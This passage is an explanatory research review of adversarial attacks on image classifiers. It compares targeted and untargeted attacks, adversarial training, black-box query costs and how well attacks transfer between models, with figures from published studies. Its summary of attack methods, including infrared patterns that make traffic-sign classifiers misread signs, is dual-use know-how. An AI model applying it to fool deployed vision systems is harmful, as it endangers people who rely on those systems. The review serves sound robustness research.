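Researchers soon also used the least-likely class in a defence called adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to classify them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to Inception v3 on ImageNet. In every batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions made against the current state of the network.

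When they made these examples with the fast gradient sign method, the attack seemed to help the classifier. The trained network correctly labelled 76.6% of ordinary images, but 88.7% of images attacked by the same method with ε = 8.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute its step, and a single step is so simple that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. In the five-class example, if the correct label of (0, 0) were B, the step would raise u and lower v. No other label gives that combination, so a network that detected it could output B from that alone. The researchers count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without it.

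Their remedy was to take one step towards the least-likely class instead, which doesn't require the correct label. When trained and tested with this method, the model scored 77.3% on ordinary images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones, so the attack no longer raised accuracy. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognise.

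The target doesn't seem to have to be the least-likely class. In a comparison of training methods, a step towards a random class gave accuracies within 0.3 percentage points of those for the least-likely class at every budget. Avoiding the true label wasn't enough by itself, though. When the fast gradient sign method used the network's own predicted label, the trained network scored only 43.2% at ε = 2, compared with about 73% for either kind of target.

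*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed label leaking even when the examples were made without the true labels, and it attributes the effect to one-step adversarial training itself. In its measurements, such training could leave the gradients at the original and the altered image slightly negatively correlated over a range of budgets, so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it.

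The defence did little against stronger attacks. Taking many steps towards the least-likely class, with ε = 16, cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), later work attributed the apparent robustness from one-step training mainly to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples even though the examples still exist.

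### The least-likely class need not be the hardest

The least-likely class can be easier to reach than other targets, even though it is ranked last. In the five-class example, the least-likely class is D, which requires a perturbation of size 2. That is the same as for B, less than the average of 2.5, and less than half the size required for C, the hardest target.

The starting probability reflects only how far a class's logit is behind, not how fast the attacker can close the gap or which other classes are in the way. D starts 7 behind Y but gains 3.5 for every unit u falls, so it catches up after 2 units. C starts only 6 behind but gains 2 per unit, so it needs 3 units. By then A scores 6 and C scores 4, and C doesn't catch up with A until u = 5.

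Published work often blurs the difference between the hardest class and the least-likely class. Carlini and Wagner define the worst case as the hardest class and say they approximate it on ImageNet with 100 random targets, but they label that column of their results "Least Likely". Gao and colleagues call the 1000th-ranked class the worst case. Zhao and colleagues use the safer term "worse-case" for their setting with low-ranked targets.

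On average, a class's rank is still a reasonable guide to how hard it is to target. Across Gao and colleagues' 5,000 photographs, attacks on an unseen network succeeded less often with each step down the ranking, from the 2nd class to the 1000th. This trend can hold even if, on many individual images, some other class is harder than the lowest-ranked one.

A paper that uses the least-likely class as a stand-in for the worst case can underestimate the perturbation the worst case requires, but it can't overestimate it. The worst-case target is the one that needs the largest perturbation, so the least-likely class needs either the same amount or less. An attack that reaches the least-likely class within a budget may therefore still be unable to reach every class. In the example, a budget of 2.1 is enough to reach D but not C. If the least-likely class really is out of reach, the worst-case target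 is too. A defender who worries about any error at all may still be vulnerable, because a budget of 1.5 is too small for D but more than enough for A.

Researchers can avoid the problem in a ten-class task by targeting each of the nine wrong classes. If there are a thousand classes, they can report the result for the least-likely class, labeled as such, alongside the result for the hardest of a stated number of random targets.

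## Why reaching a chosen class takes a larger change

On a known model, an untargeted attacker only has to reach the nearest wrong class, while a targeted attacker has to reach a particular class that is usually further away. The target class's logit must exceed the logit of every other class, not just that of the correct one. The extra distance also makes the search harder, because gradients measured at the original input become less reliable as the input moves away from it.

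### The cheapest of many

An untargeted attack needs only the smallest change that reaches any wrong class. In the five-class example, that change has size 1, while a random target takes a change of 2.5 on average. This difference tends to grow with the number of classes. Suppose the sizes of the changes needed to reach n wrong classes were independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random target would take a change of 0.5 on average for any n, but the easiest target would take 1/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.1 for nine wrong classes and 0.001 for 999. The real effect is much weaker because the sizes are neither independent nor evenly spread in practice.

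### Overtaking every class

A targeted attack succeeds once the target t has the highest logit of all. With linear logits, this means that

(w_t − w_k) · δ ≥ z_k − z_t for every class k other than t

where the z's are the logits at the start. By the same argument as for the distance to a single boundary, each condition requires δ to have a length of at least (z_k − z_t) / ‖w_t − w_k‖₂. All the conditions must hold at once, so the most demanding one gives a lower bound:

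cost of t ≥ the largest value of (z_k − z_t) / ‖w_t − w_k‖₂ over all k ≠ t

For class C, the conditions are:

| Class that C must beat | Its lead over C at the start | Length of the difference in weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| D | −1 | 5.5 | none, C already leads |

Raising u also raises A, so C gains only 1 on A for each unit. C therefore overtakes Y at u = 3 but doesn't take the lead until u = 5. Related classes probably have the same effect on real networks. A change that makes a photograph of a cat score higher as a husky is likely to raise its score as a malamute too, and an attacker who wants "husky" has to get the husky score above the malamute score.

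Removing A from the classifier would reduce the change needed to reach C from 5 to 3. It would also increase the change needed for an untargeted attack from 1 to 2, because B and D would then be the nearest wrong classes. In general, adding a class without changing the other logits never makes the untargeted goal harder or an existing target easier to reach.

For all four targets in the example, the bound equals the size of the smallest change that reaches the target, but it can be too low when the conditions require moves in different directions. For the earlier goal of pushing Y out of the top two, the two conditions require moves of 1 and 2 separately, but meeting both requires a move of 2.24.

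To get the exact cost, one has to find the shortest δ that meets every condition, which is a standard problem in quadratic programming. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, built a targeted attack around it. For ordinary classifiers, their solution amounts to

δ = the sum, over every k ≠ t, of λ_k (w_t − w_k), with no λ_k below zero

Each term raises the target's score relative to one rival's, and a rival that the target would outscore anyway gets a weight of zero. When the target is C, only A has a nonzero weight, so δ = 5 · (1, 0).

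### Slopes that go out of date

If a network's logits were exactly linear, JMA would need only one step. In practice, when the required change is large, that step sometimes fails to reach the chosen class. Tondi and colleagues then take a short step in the same direction, recompute the slopes and try again.

Recomputing the gradient after each step can make targeted attacks much more successful. Carlini and Wagner searched over step sizes for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and recorded a failure only if no size worked. On ImageNet, the method succeeded on 100% of images for the untargeted goal, 2% for a random target and 0% for the least-likely class. Taking many small steps, with a new gradient each time, succeeded on 100%, 99% and 98%. Nearly all the targets were therefore reachable, but almost never by a single step in the initial direction, whatever its size.

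Tasks with ten classes gave the same pattern. With a random target, a one-step attack succeeded on 42% of handwritten digits from MNIST and 51% of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. With the hardest target, it succeeded on 0% and 1%, respectively. Attacks that repeated the step always succeeded.

The first slope is especially uninformative for some objectives, such as the target's probability. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial example. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start. In the five-class example, the logit of C has a slope of 2 along u everywhere, but its probability has a slope of 0.003 at (0, 0) and 0.25 at (5, 0).

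The contrast was far greater on their networks, where the average slope of one loss based on the target's probability was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. An attacker who adds such a loss to the size of the change must give the loss an enormous weight to start the search. Once the slope steepens, that same weight leaves the size of the change with almost no effect on the search.

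Outdated slopes don't affect the smallest change that would reach the target, but they can make an attack program miss it and report a larger one.

### Costs measured on images

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks use logits to avoid the flat start. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, highest logit among the other classes − logit of t)

The second term compares the target class with the highest-scoring other class and becomes zero once the target scores higher. The attack searches for the smallest c that still succeeds, which gives the size of the change as much weight as possible.

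They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and reached every target. The mean sizes, with pixel values from 0 to 1, were:

| Dataset | Norm | Easiest target (ImageNet: untargeted) | Random target | Hardest target (ImageNet: least likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
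| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Measured by L2 distance, reaching a random target on ImageNet took three times the untargeted change, and reaching the least-likely class took seven times the untargeted change. On MNIST, the random and hardest targets took only 1.3 and 1.9 times the change needed for the easiest target. This fits the idea that with more classes, the easiest one to reach needs a smaller change relative to the rest, although the networks and images also differ in many other ways.

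The ratios depend heavily on the norm. On ImageNet, reaching the least-likely class required changing 5,200 pixels, over a hundred times as many as the untargeted goal but still only about 6% of the image. Under L∞ the ratio was just 2.5, partly because the untargeted change, 0.004, was already the smallest an 8-bit image can record.

The first and last ImageNet columns may show the easiest and hardest of 100 random targets, as described in the paper's text, despite their labels. If so, the changes needed to reach each of the 999 wrong classes would span a wider range than in these columns.

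The mean size of the change can mislead when some attacks fail, because the average leaves out failed attacks. One of the weaker objectives that Carlini and Wagner tried on MNIST gave a mean of 4.55 for the easiest target, 3.22 for a random one and 2.93 for the hardest, which makes harder targets seem to need smaller changes. But attacks using this objective succeeded only 80%, 44% and 18% of the time, respectively, so the mean for the hardest target covers only the few attempts that worked.

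### Further away or out of reach?

When the attacker knows the model and it has no defense, a harder goal usually requires a larger change or more computation, but the attacker still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner's attacks each took at most a few minutes per image. Attacks can also succeed on models with many classes. In the preprint *JMA* (2024), the attack reached random targets for 99% to 100% of 200 images on a vision transformer with 2,000 classes, after an average of 12 to 27 iterations.

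A target class can be unreachable. If the five-class example had a sixth class with a constant logit of 2, that class would always score below Y, and no input would ever get its label. But if a classifier recognises a class at all, the attacker can find at least one input with that label. The targeted attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from the closest sample image that the network already assigns to the target class, then follows the class boundary towards the original image. The attack therefore begins with a successful example and only has to bring it closer to the original.

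Because a targeted attack needs a larger change, it succeeds less often than an untargeted one under the same budget. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues' untargeted attack failed on 37.0% of images with an L∞ budget of 0.0006. Their targeted attack needed a budget of 0.002, over three times as large, to reach the same failure rate.

Adversarial training increases the change needed to reach each class, so fewer classes are within reach on the same budget. Suppose it doubled every required change in the five-class example. With a budget of 2.1, an untargeted attacker could still reach A, which would now require a change of 2, but B and D would each require 4 and be out of reach. The success rate for random targets would fall from 75% to 25%, while the untargeted rate would stay at 100%.

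Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest something similar. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, Brendel and colleagues found median L2 costs of 0.72 for the untargeted goal and 1.16 for the targeted one. Carlini and Wagner's means for an undefended network were 0.17 for the easiest target and 0.33 for a random one. A budget of 0.9 is well above both typical costs on the undefended network, but on the trained one it covers only the untargeted cost. (The comparison is rough, since the networks differ and one pair of figures is medians and the other means.)

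A defence can also make attacks fail without making the required change much larger. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, stopped every earlier attack that Carlini and Wagner tried, largely by making gradients vanish. Their own attacks still reached every target, and the mean L2 change for a random target on MNIST rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. The earlier attacks therefore failed much more because their search was blocked than because the target class was far away.

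### Paying in queries

An attacker who sees only a model's output probabilities can't compute gradients and has to find a direction by trial and error. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a well-known method for doing this. SimBA picks a random direction, such as one colour value of one pixel, and tries a small step in that direction and then in the opposite one. It keeps a step that lowers the probability of the correct class if the goal is untargeted, or raises the probability of the target class if the goal is targeted.

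On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an attack that changes single pixels took a median of 944 queries for the untargeted goal and 7,038 for a random target. A version that uses smooth wave patterns instead took 582 and 4,854 respectively, but it failed to reach the target on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries. Google's image service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the median attack with the pixel version would cost about $1.40 for the untargeted goal and $10.60 for a random target.

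More queries also mean a larger change. Every step SimBA keeps has an L2 length of 0.2 and is at right angles to the others, so T steps produce a change of length 0.2√T. The ratio of the two medians is 7.5, and keeping 7.5 times as many steps would make the change 2.7 times as long.

Later attacks are more efficient, but a large gap remains. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, estimate gradients from the output probabilities and then follow the class boundary to shorten the change. They compared this method with Square Attack, which tries random squares of noise. On ResNet-50, with an L2 limit of 4, the success rates were:

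| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 75.2% | 98.8% | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| GSBA | 74.9% | 99.6% | 71.6% | 98.6% |

GSBA needed about ten times as many queries to do nearly as well on the targeted goal as on the untargeted one. The gap widens when the permitted change is smaller. With an L2 limit of 2 and 10,000 queries, GSBA succeeded in 94.6% of untargeted attacks and 23.4% of targeted ones.

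Whether aiming at a class makes an attack harder depends on which class is chosen. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran SimBA on 100 photographs with a fixed number of steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Against ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 43% of them when untargeted and 14% when given a random target. When it ran untargeted for a few steps and then aimed for whichever wrong class had the highest probability, it succeeded on 70%. For a version of Square Attack that only lowers the probability of the correct class, the corresponding rates were 81%, 53% and 94%.

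Tariolle and Yger think an attack that only lowers the correct class's probability wastes queries by moving toward one wrong class and then another. When they gave Square Attack a loss that compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, fixing a target no longer helped, and the attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without one.

On two adversarially trained networks, aiming for a promising class made no significant difference. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, with or without a target. On the larger network, most images were either misclassified within 100 steps or still classified correctly when the steps ran out, which left few cases where a better direction could help. These tests used only promising targets, so they don't show that a random target would be as easy to reach.

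The choice of target also matters in attacks on traffic signs. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, use a torch and a printed film to project infrared patterns that a camera can detect but people can't see. In simulations with German signs, they needed 28 queries on average to get a speed-limit sign read as the highest limit, with a success rate above 99%. Getting one read as the lowest limit took about 128 queries, with success rates up to 96.1%. Getting a stop sign read as a speed-limit sign was hardest, and succeeded at most 76.4% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because the two kinds of sign look so different.

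### Is the gap due to weak algorithms?

Attack programs only find upper bounds on the smallest change needed, and part of the measured gap clearly comes from poor targeted algorithms. Using many small gradient-sign steps on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L∞ change of 0.004 for the untargeted goal and 0.03 for the least-likely class, a ratio of 7.5. Their own attack reduced the least-likely-class figure to 0.01 and the ratio to 2.5.

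A weak untargeted algorithm can hide the gap between the changes needed for untargeted and targeted goals. On ImageNet, DeepFool's untargeted changes had a mean L2 size of 0.91, almost the same as the 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed for a random target. But their attack needed only 0.32 for the untargeted goal.

Brendel and colleagues provide a better test, because they ran both goals with a stronger attack and compared it with Carlini and Wagner's after tuning the settings of both. The median L2 sizes were:

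| Network | Untargeted, Carlini and Wagner | Targeted, Carlini and Wagner | Ratio | Untargeted, Brendel and colleagues | Targeted, Brendel and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 4.79 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 4.06 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.09 | 2.09 | 1.9 | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
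| ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 3.1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |

On the first network, the stronger attack reduced the size of both the targeted and untargeted changes by almost two thirds, leaving their ratio unchanged. The ratio fell noticeably only for logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, where the targeted change was still more than five times as large as the untargeted one. A better algorithm might narrow the gap further, but these results give little reason to expect it to disappear.

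Tondi and colleagues call most targeted attacks "highly suboptimal". Their criticism applies mainly to classifiers that don't have one output per class. Some of these classifiers give each class a code across several outputs, so an attacker has to change many outputs together. On a traffic-sign classifier of this kind, their attack, JMA, succeeded on 98% of images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on about 30% with changes of similar size.

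For ordinary classifiers, Tondi and colleagues accept that concentrating on the target's logit is "approximately optimal". Their results on an ordinary traffic-sign classifier are consistent with this, since JMA made larger changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack. Even when JMA was set to make smaller changes, which lowered its success rate to 81%, they were about twice the size of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. At its most successful setting, JMA reached 98% of the targets in about 2.5 seconds per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 82% in about 31 minutes.

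## Why a chosen class rarely carries over to another model

On a known model, an attacker who misses the target class can keep changing the input until the model predicts that class. An attacker working on a surrogate can't see the victim model's prediction, so they don't know how much more to change the input or in which direction.

Suppose the five-class example is the surrogate, and the victim is identical except that C's weight on u is 1.8 instead of 2. Both models give the label Y to the same inputs, so every untargeted example made on the surrogate also works on the victim. Suppose the attacker then targets C and stops at (5.5, 0). On the surrogate, C scores 9 and A scores 8.5. On the victim, A still scores 8.5 but C scores only 7.9, and C doesn't overtake A until u = 6.25. The victim gives the input the label A, which is wrong but isn't the class the attacker chose.

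### What counts as a transfer

G(x′) is the victim's label for an example x′ made on the surrogate. The untargeted transfer rate is the share of examples where G(x′) differs from the true label y, and the targeted transfer rate is the share where G(x′) equals the chosen class t. On the same set of examples, the targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted rate.

Researchers differ over which examples to include:

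- All of them. Wang and colleagues count every example that the victim gets wrong and divide by the total.
- Only those whose originals the victim labels correctly. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* uses 100 images that all five of its networks get right.
- Only those that fooled the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call the resulting share the fooling rate.
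- Only those that fooled the surrogate and whose originals both models label correctly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, uses this definition.

The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images that the surrogate labels correctly, and the victim mislabels 20 of the originals. The attack fools the surrogate on 80 images, including 16 of those 20. The victim still mislabels the 20 and makes 16 new errors, all on images that fooled the surrogate. The untargeted transfer rate is then 36%, 20%, 40% or 25%, in the order of the list.

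Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny prefers the strictest definition because the others also depend on the models' accuracy or on how well the attack works on the surrogate. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) instead fixes one adversarial image and considers how likely a randomly drawn victim model is to give it the target label.

Images that the victim already mislabels inflate the untargeted rate much more than the targeted one, because the wrong label is rarely the target.

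### The first measurements

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* was the first study of targeted transfer and used five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each image, the researchers hand-picked a target class far in meaning from the correct one.

Untargeted examples from an optimisation-based attack transferred in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of networks. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square difference of about 23 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, whereas an L∞ limit of 16 would cap this difference at 16. Examples with a difference below 2 also fooled the surrogate, the network used to make them, but transferred poorly. Targeted examples made with existing methods almost never kept their target label on another network.

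The researchers then attacked several networks at once, and for the first time a large proportion of targeted examples transferred. Some also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image service whose model, training data and list of labels the researchers did not know.

### The same victims under both goals

Ten years later, the best attacks transfer a chosen class to most undefended networks. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues used the same images, surrogate (ResNet-50) and L∞ budget (16/255) for untargeted and targeted attacks. The untargeted attacks took 10 steps, and the targeted attacks took 300 steps towards a target class specified for each image.

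The following table compares two attacks that the benchmark ran under both goals. Both transform the image before computing each gradient. DeCoWA warps it, while L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. The last row is for an adversarially trained network.

| Victim | DeCoWA, untargeted | DeCoWA, targeted | L2T, untargeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 20.7% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
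| MobileNet-v2 | 97.7% | 21.7% | 94.2% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 94.2% | 15.3% | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT | 59.8% | 7.2% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| PiT | 63.9% | 26.7% | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Visformer | 82.6% | 58.3% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| Swin | 75.6% | 31.5% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 50.5% | 0.1% | 48.6% | 0.2% |

Averaged over the seven undefended victim models, DeCoWA reaches 82% on the untargeted goal and L2T reaches 85%. On the targeted goal, DeCoWA reaches only 26%, while L2T reaches 78%. An attack's untargeted rate is therefore a poor guide to its targeted rate. On Visformer, L2T's targeted rate is higher than its untargeted rate, which is possible because the two rates come from different examples, made with different numbers of steps.

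L2T is the exception among the targeted attacks. The benchmark's figures put it ahead on every undefended victim, although the text names Everywhere, an attack designed for the targeted goal, as the best. Everywhere reached 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT, and most of the other attacks did much worse.

ResNet-50 is also a favourable surrogate. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) made targeted examples on four networks using the logit loss, which only raises the logit of the target class. With random targets, the average transfer rate to four other networks was 38.6% from ResNet-50, 24.2% from DenseNet-121, 7.7% from VGG-16 and 2.1% from Inception-v3. With the least-likely class as the target, the rate from ResNet-50 fell to 25.8% and the rate from DenseNet-121 fell to 12.3%.

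### What the adversarially trained victim shows

On the benchmark's adversarially trained network, every targeted attack except OPS reached the target class on at most 0.3% of images. Untargeted attacks on the same network had much higher success rates, but most of those errors probably have nothing to do with the attack. Ten plain gradient-sign steps gave a rate of 39.7%, although the undefended ViT misclassified only 7.5% of the same images. A single large step gave 40.0%, and most of the other attacks gave between 39% and 50%.

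The most likely explanation is that the network mislabels nearly 40% of the images without any attack and the benchmark's formula counts those errors as successes. If so, only about nine percentage points of L2T's 48.6% are new errors, or roughly 15% of the images the network would otherwise have labelled correctly.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also supports this reading. It tested 500 images that all its models labelled correctly before the attack. Seven attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% to 2.2% of them. These rates are far below the 40% floor, although the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because this study used a smaller budget of 4/255.

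The OPS figures don't fit the rest of the benchmark. OPS reached the target on 45.2% of images on the adversarially trained network but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. It also scored 36.3% against randomised smoothing, where no other targeted attack exceeded 0.4%. These numbers contradict the benchmark's text, according to which all the targeted attacks had limited effect on defences. The OPS entries for defences may be high because they count any wrong label as a success. Until someone repeats the test, these figures are weak evidence that a chosen class transfers to a defended model.

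Not every defence blocks targeted transfer. Against HGD, which removes noise from the image before classification, the L2T attack still reached its target 86.8% of the time.

### Where the correct class ends and what lies beyond it

Separately trained networks seem to agree more about which inputs belong to the correct class than about how to classify the neighbouring inputs. An untargeted attack needs only the first kind of agreement to carry over to another model, as in the example with C's altered weight.

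*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that different networks' gradients were at right angles, but their decision boundaries were well aligned. The steepest direction on one network can therefore be nearly flat on another, even though a long enough move along it crosses a boundary on both. Results from Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that the victim model's ranking of the classes then influences the new label.

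Zeng and colleagues studied this disagreement between networks by highlighting the parts of an image that most affect each network's score for a given class. According to earlier work they cite, these regions overlap between networks when the class is the correct one. For the target class, they overlapped much less. In one example, the attack made the surrogate detect a marmoset based mainly on the lower part of a crown of flowers, while the region that most affected ResNet-50's marmoset score was in the lower right of the image.

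They then measured what share of the victim's highlighted region also lay within the surrogate's, using VGG-16 as the surrogate and averaging over 200 images. Their remedy, Everywhere, divides the image into 16 blocks. At each step it picks nine of them, places each on a blank background, and pushes all nine and the whole image towards the same target. The researchers hope that at least one of the resulting "marmosets" will be where the victim looks. With cross-entropy as the loss, the results were:

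| Victim | Overlap, ordinary attack | Overlap, with Everywhere | Targeted transfer, ordinary attack | Targeted transfer, with Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 65% | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 38% | 64% | 0.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 50% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Overlap and transfer rose together, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since working on many partial images could also make the change less specific to the surrogate. Overlap also seems to be only part of the answer, because Everywhere raised Inception-v3's overlap to 50%, yet the target transferred in only 1.8% of cases.

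### Fitting the surrogate too closely

A targeted attack can also succeed on the surrogate by exploiting details that no other network shares. In the benchmark, an attack called SU reached its target for every image on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but for only 6.2% of images on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. L2T also reached every target on ResNet-50 but did 13 times better than SU on VGG-16, so success rates on the surrogate didn't predict this difference.

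If overfitting is a cause, making the attack's task more varied should help. Many attacks do this by changing the image at random before computing each gradient. DIM, one of the earliest, resizes the image and pads its edges. Gu and colleagues report that applying the transformation more often improves transfer and only slightly reduces success on the surrogate, as one would expect from less overfitting. L2T extends the idea to combinations of transformations.

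Using several surrogates should help for the same reason, but the benefit depends on how they differ. The benchmark included the method from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, which averages the predictions of several networks. Against the four transformer-based victims, this method caused errors in 32% to 68% of cases but reached the target in fewer than 1%. The networks it averaged for the untargeted test were all convolutional, so the examples may have fitted features that such networks share. MBA, which attacks many sampled variants of a surrogate, reached the target for 14.8% to 68.5% of images against the same four victims.

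### Slipping back to the original class

Another proposed cause is that the victim model still predicts the original label. A targeted attack can rank the target class first on the surrogate with the correct class close behind, so a small difference between the models may reverse the order of the two classes. This is plausible because Zhang and Wu found that the correct class often stays in the top five after a targeted attack.

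Attacks that also suppress the original class improve targeted transfer only modestly. Zeng and colleagues compared the logit loss with SH, a method that suppresses the correct class and the other high-scoring classes. SH raised the average targeted transfer rate by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the surrogate.

The Po+Trip attack replaces the cross-entropy loss and adds a term that pushes the image away from its original class. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports success rates on VGG-16 of 9.6% for cross-entropy, 15.2% for Po+Trip and 40.0% for the logit loss. The logit loss has no term for the original class, so images returning to that class can't be the main obstacle for these attacks. A direct test would count how many failed targeted examples return to the correct label and how many end up in a third class.

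### Surrogates with a little robustness

Springer and colleagues changed the surrogate rather than the attack. They used versions of ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training against L2 changes of different sizes. They then made targeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and used every class as a target exactly once. With the logit loss and an L∞ budget of 16/255, the targeted transfer rates were:

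| Surrogate's training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Against changes up to 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Against changes up to 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is an especially hard victim because it learned to match images with short descriptions instead of choosing from ImageNet's list of classes. Even so, using a slightly robust surrogate raised the attack's success rate from almost zero to 11.2%.

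The researchers explain this in terms of features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns that a small change can alter, and two ordinary networks may rely on different ones. Slight adversarial training seems to give the surrogate features that overlap with those of every victim they tested. With too much adversarial training, the surrogate stops responding to fragile patterns that ordinary victims still use, so the attack no longer alters them. This would explain why the rates on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 fall again in the last row.

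To check this, Springer and colleagues made examples that target a chosen pattern of activity in the network's last hidden layer instead of a chosen label. These also transferred much better from slightly robust surrogates than from ordinary ones, as the explanation predicts.

In their experiments, targeted examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 failed against adversarially trained victims, but the success rate rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. The benchmark's near-zero rates, at most 0.3%, therefore apply to attacks from ordinary surrogates, and an attacker with a robust surrogate may do better.

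Reported rates vary considerably between studies. With ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VGG-16 as the victim, the logit loss and a budget of 16/255, the targeted transfer rate was 22.8% in the benchmark, 40.0% for Springer and colleagues and 61.9% for Zeng and colleagues. In the benchmark, the attack reached its target on the surrogate for only 57.2% of images. If every example that transferred also succeeded on the surrogate, counting only examples that succeeded there would raise the benchmark's transfer rate to 40%. The benchmark recommends newer ResNet-50 weights that make the network more robust, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

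### Shared weakness or a damaged image?

A large enough change may fool many networks simply by damaging the image, in which case a high untargeted transfer rate wouldn't show that the networks share a weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that the usual budget of 16/255 is large enough to do this. They use targeted transfer as one of their checks because random damage may produce a wrong label but is unlikely to produce the one the attacker chose.

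They made examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on three other undefended networks: ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The average transfer rates for five of the attacks were:

| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 16/255 | Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | Targeted, ε = 16/255 | Targeted, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
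| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

Some of the zero transfer rates are weak evidence about transfer, because the attack had already failed on the surrogate. With a budget of 4/255, AWT never reached its target on ResNet-50, and BFA reached its target on only 23.4% of images. Projected gradient descent and OPS provide better evidence, because they reached 99.4% and 95.0% of their targets on the surrogate, yet almost none of those successes transferred.

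The attacks took only 10 steps, which is few for a targeted attack, and L2T was not among them. In the benchmark, L2T reached its target on 84.3% of images on a Swin network at 16/255. The low targeted rates at that budget are therefore specific to these attacks and settings, and other attacks can exceed them. L2T has no comparable result at 4/255, and the researchers consider targeted transfer with such a small budget too strict to be the main test.

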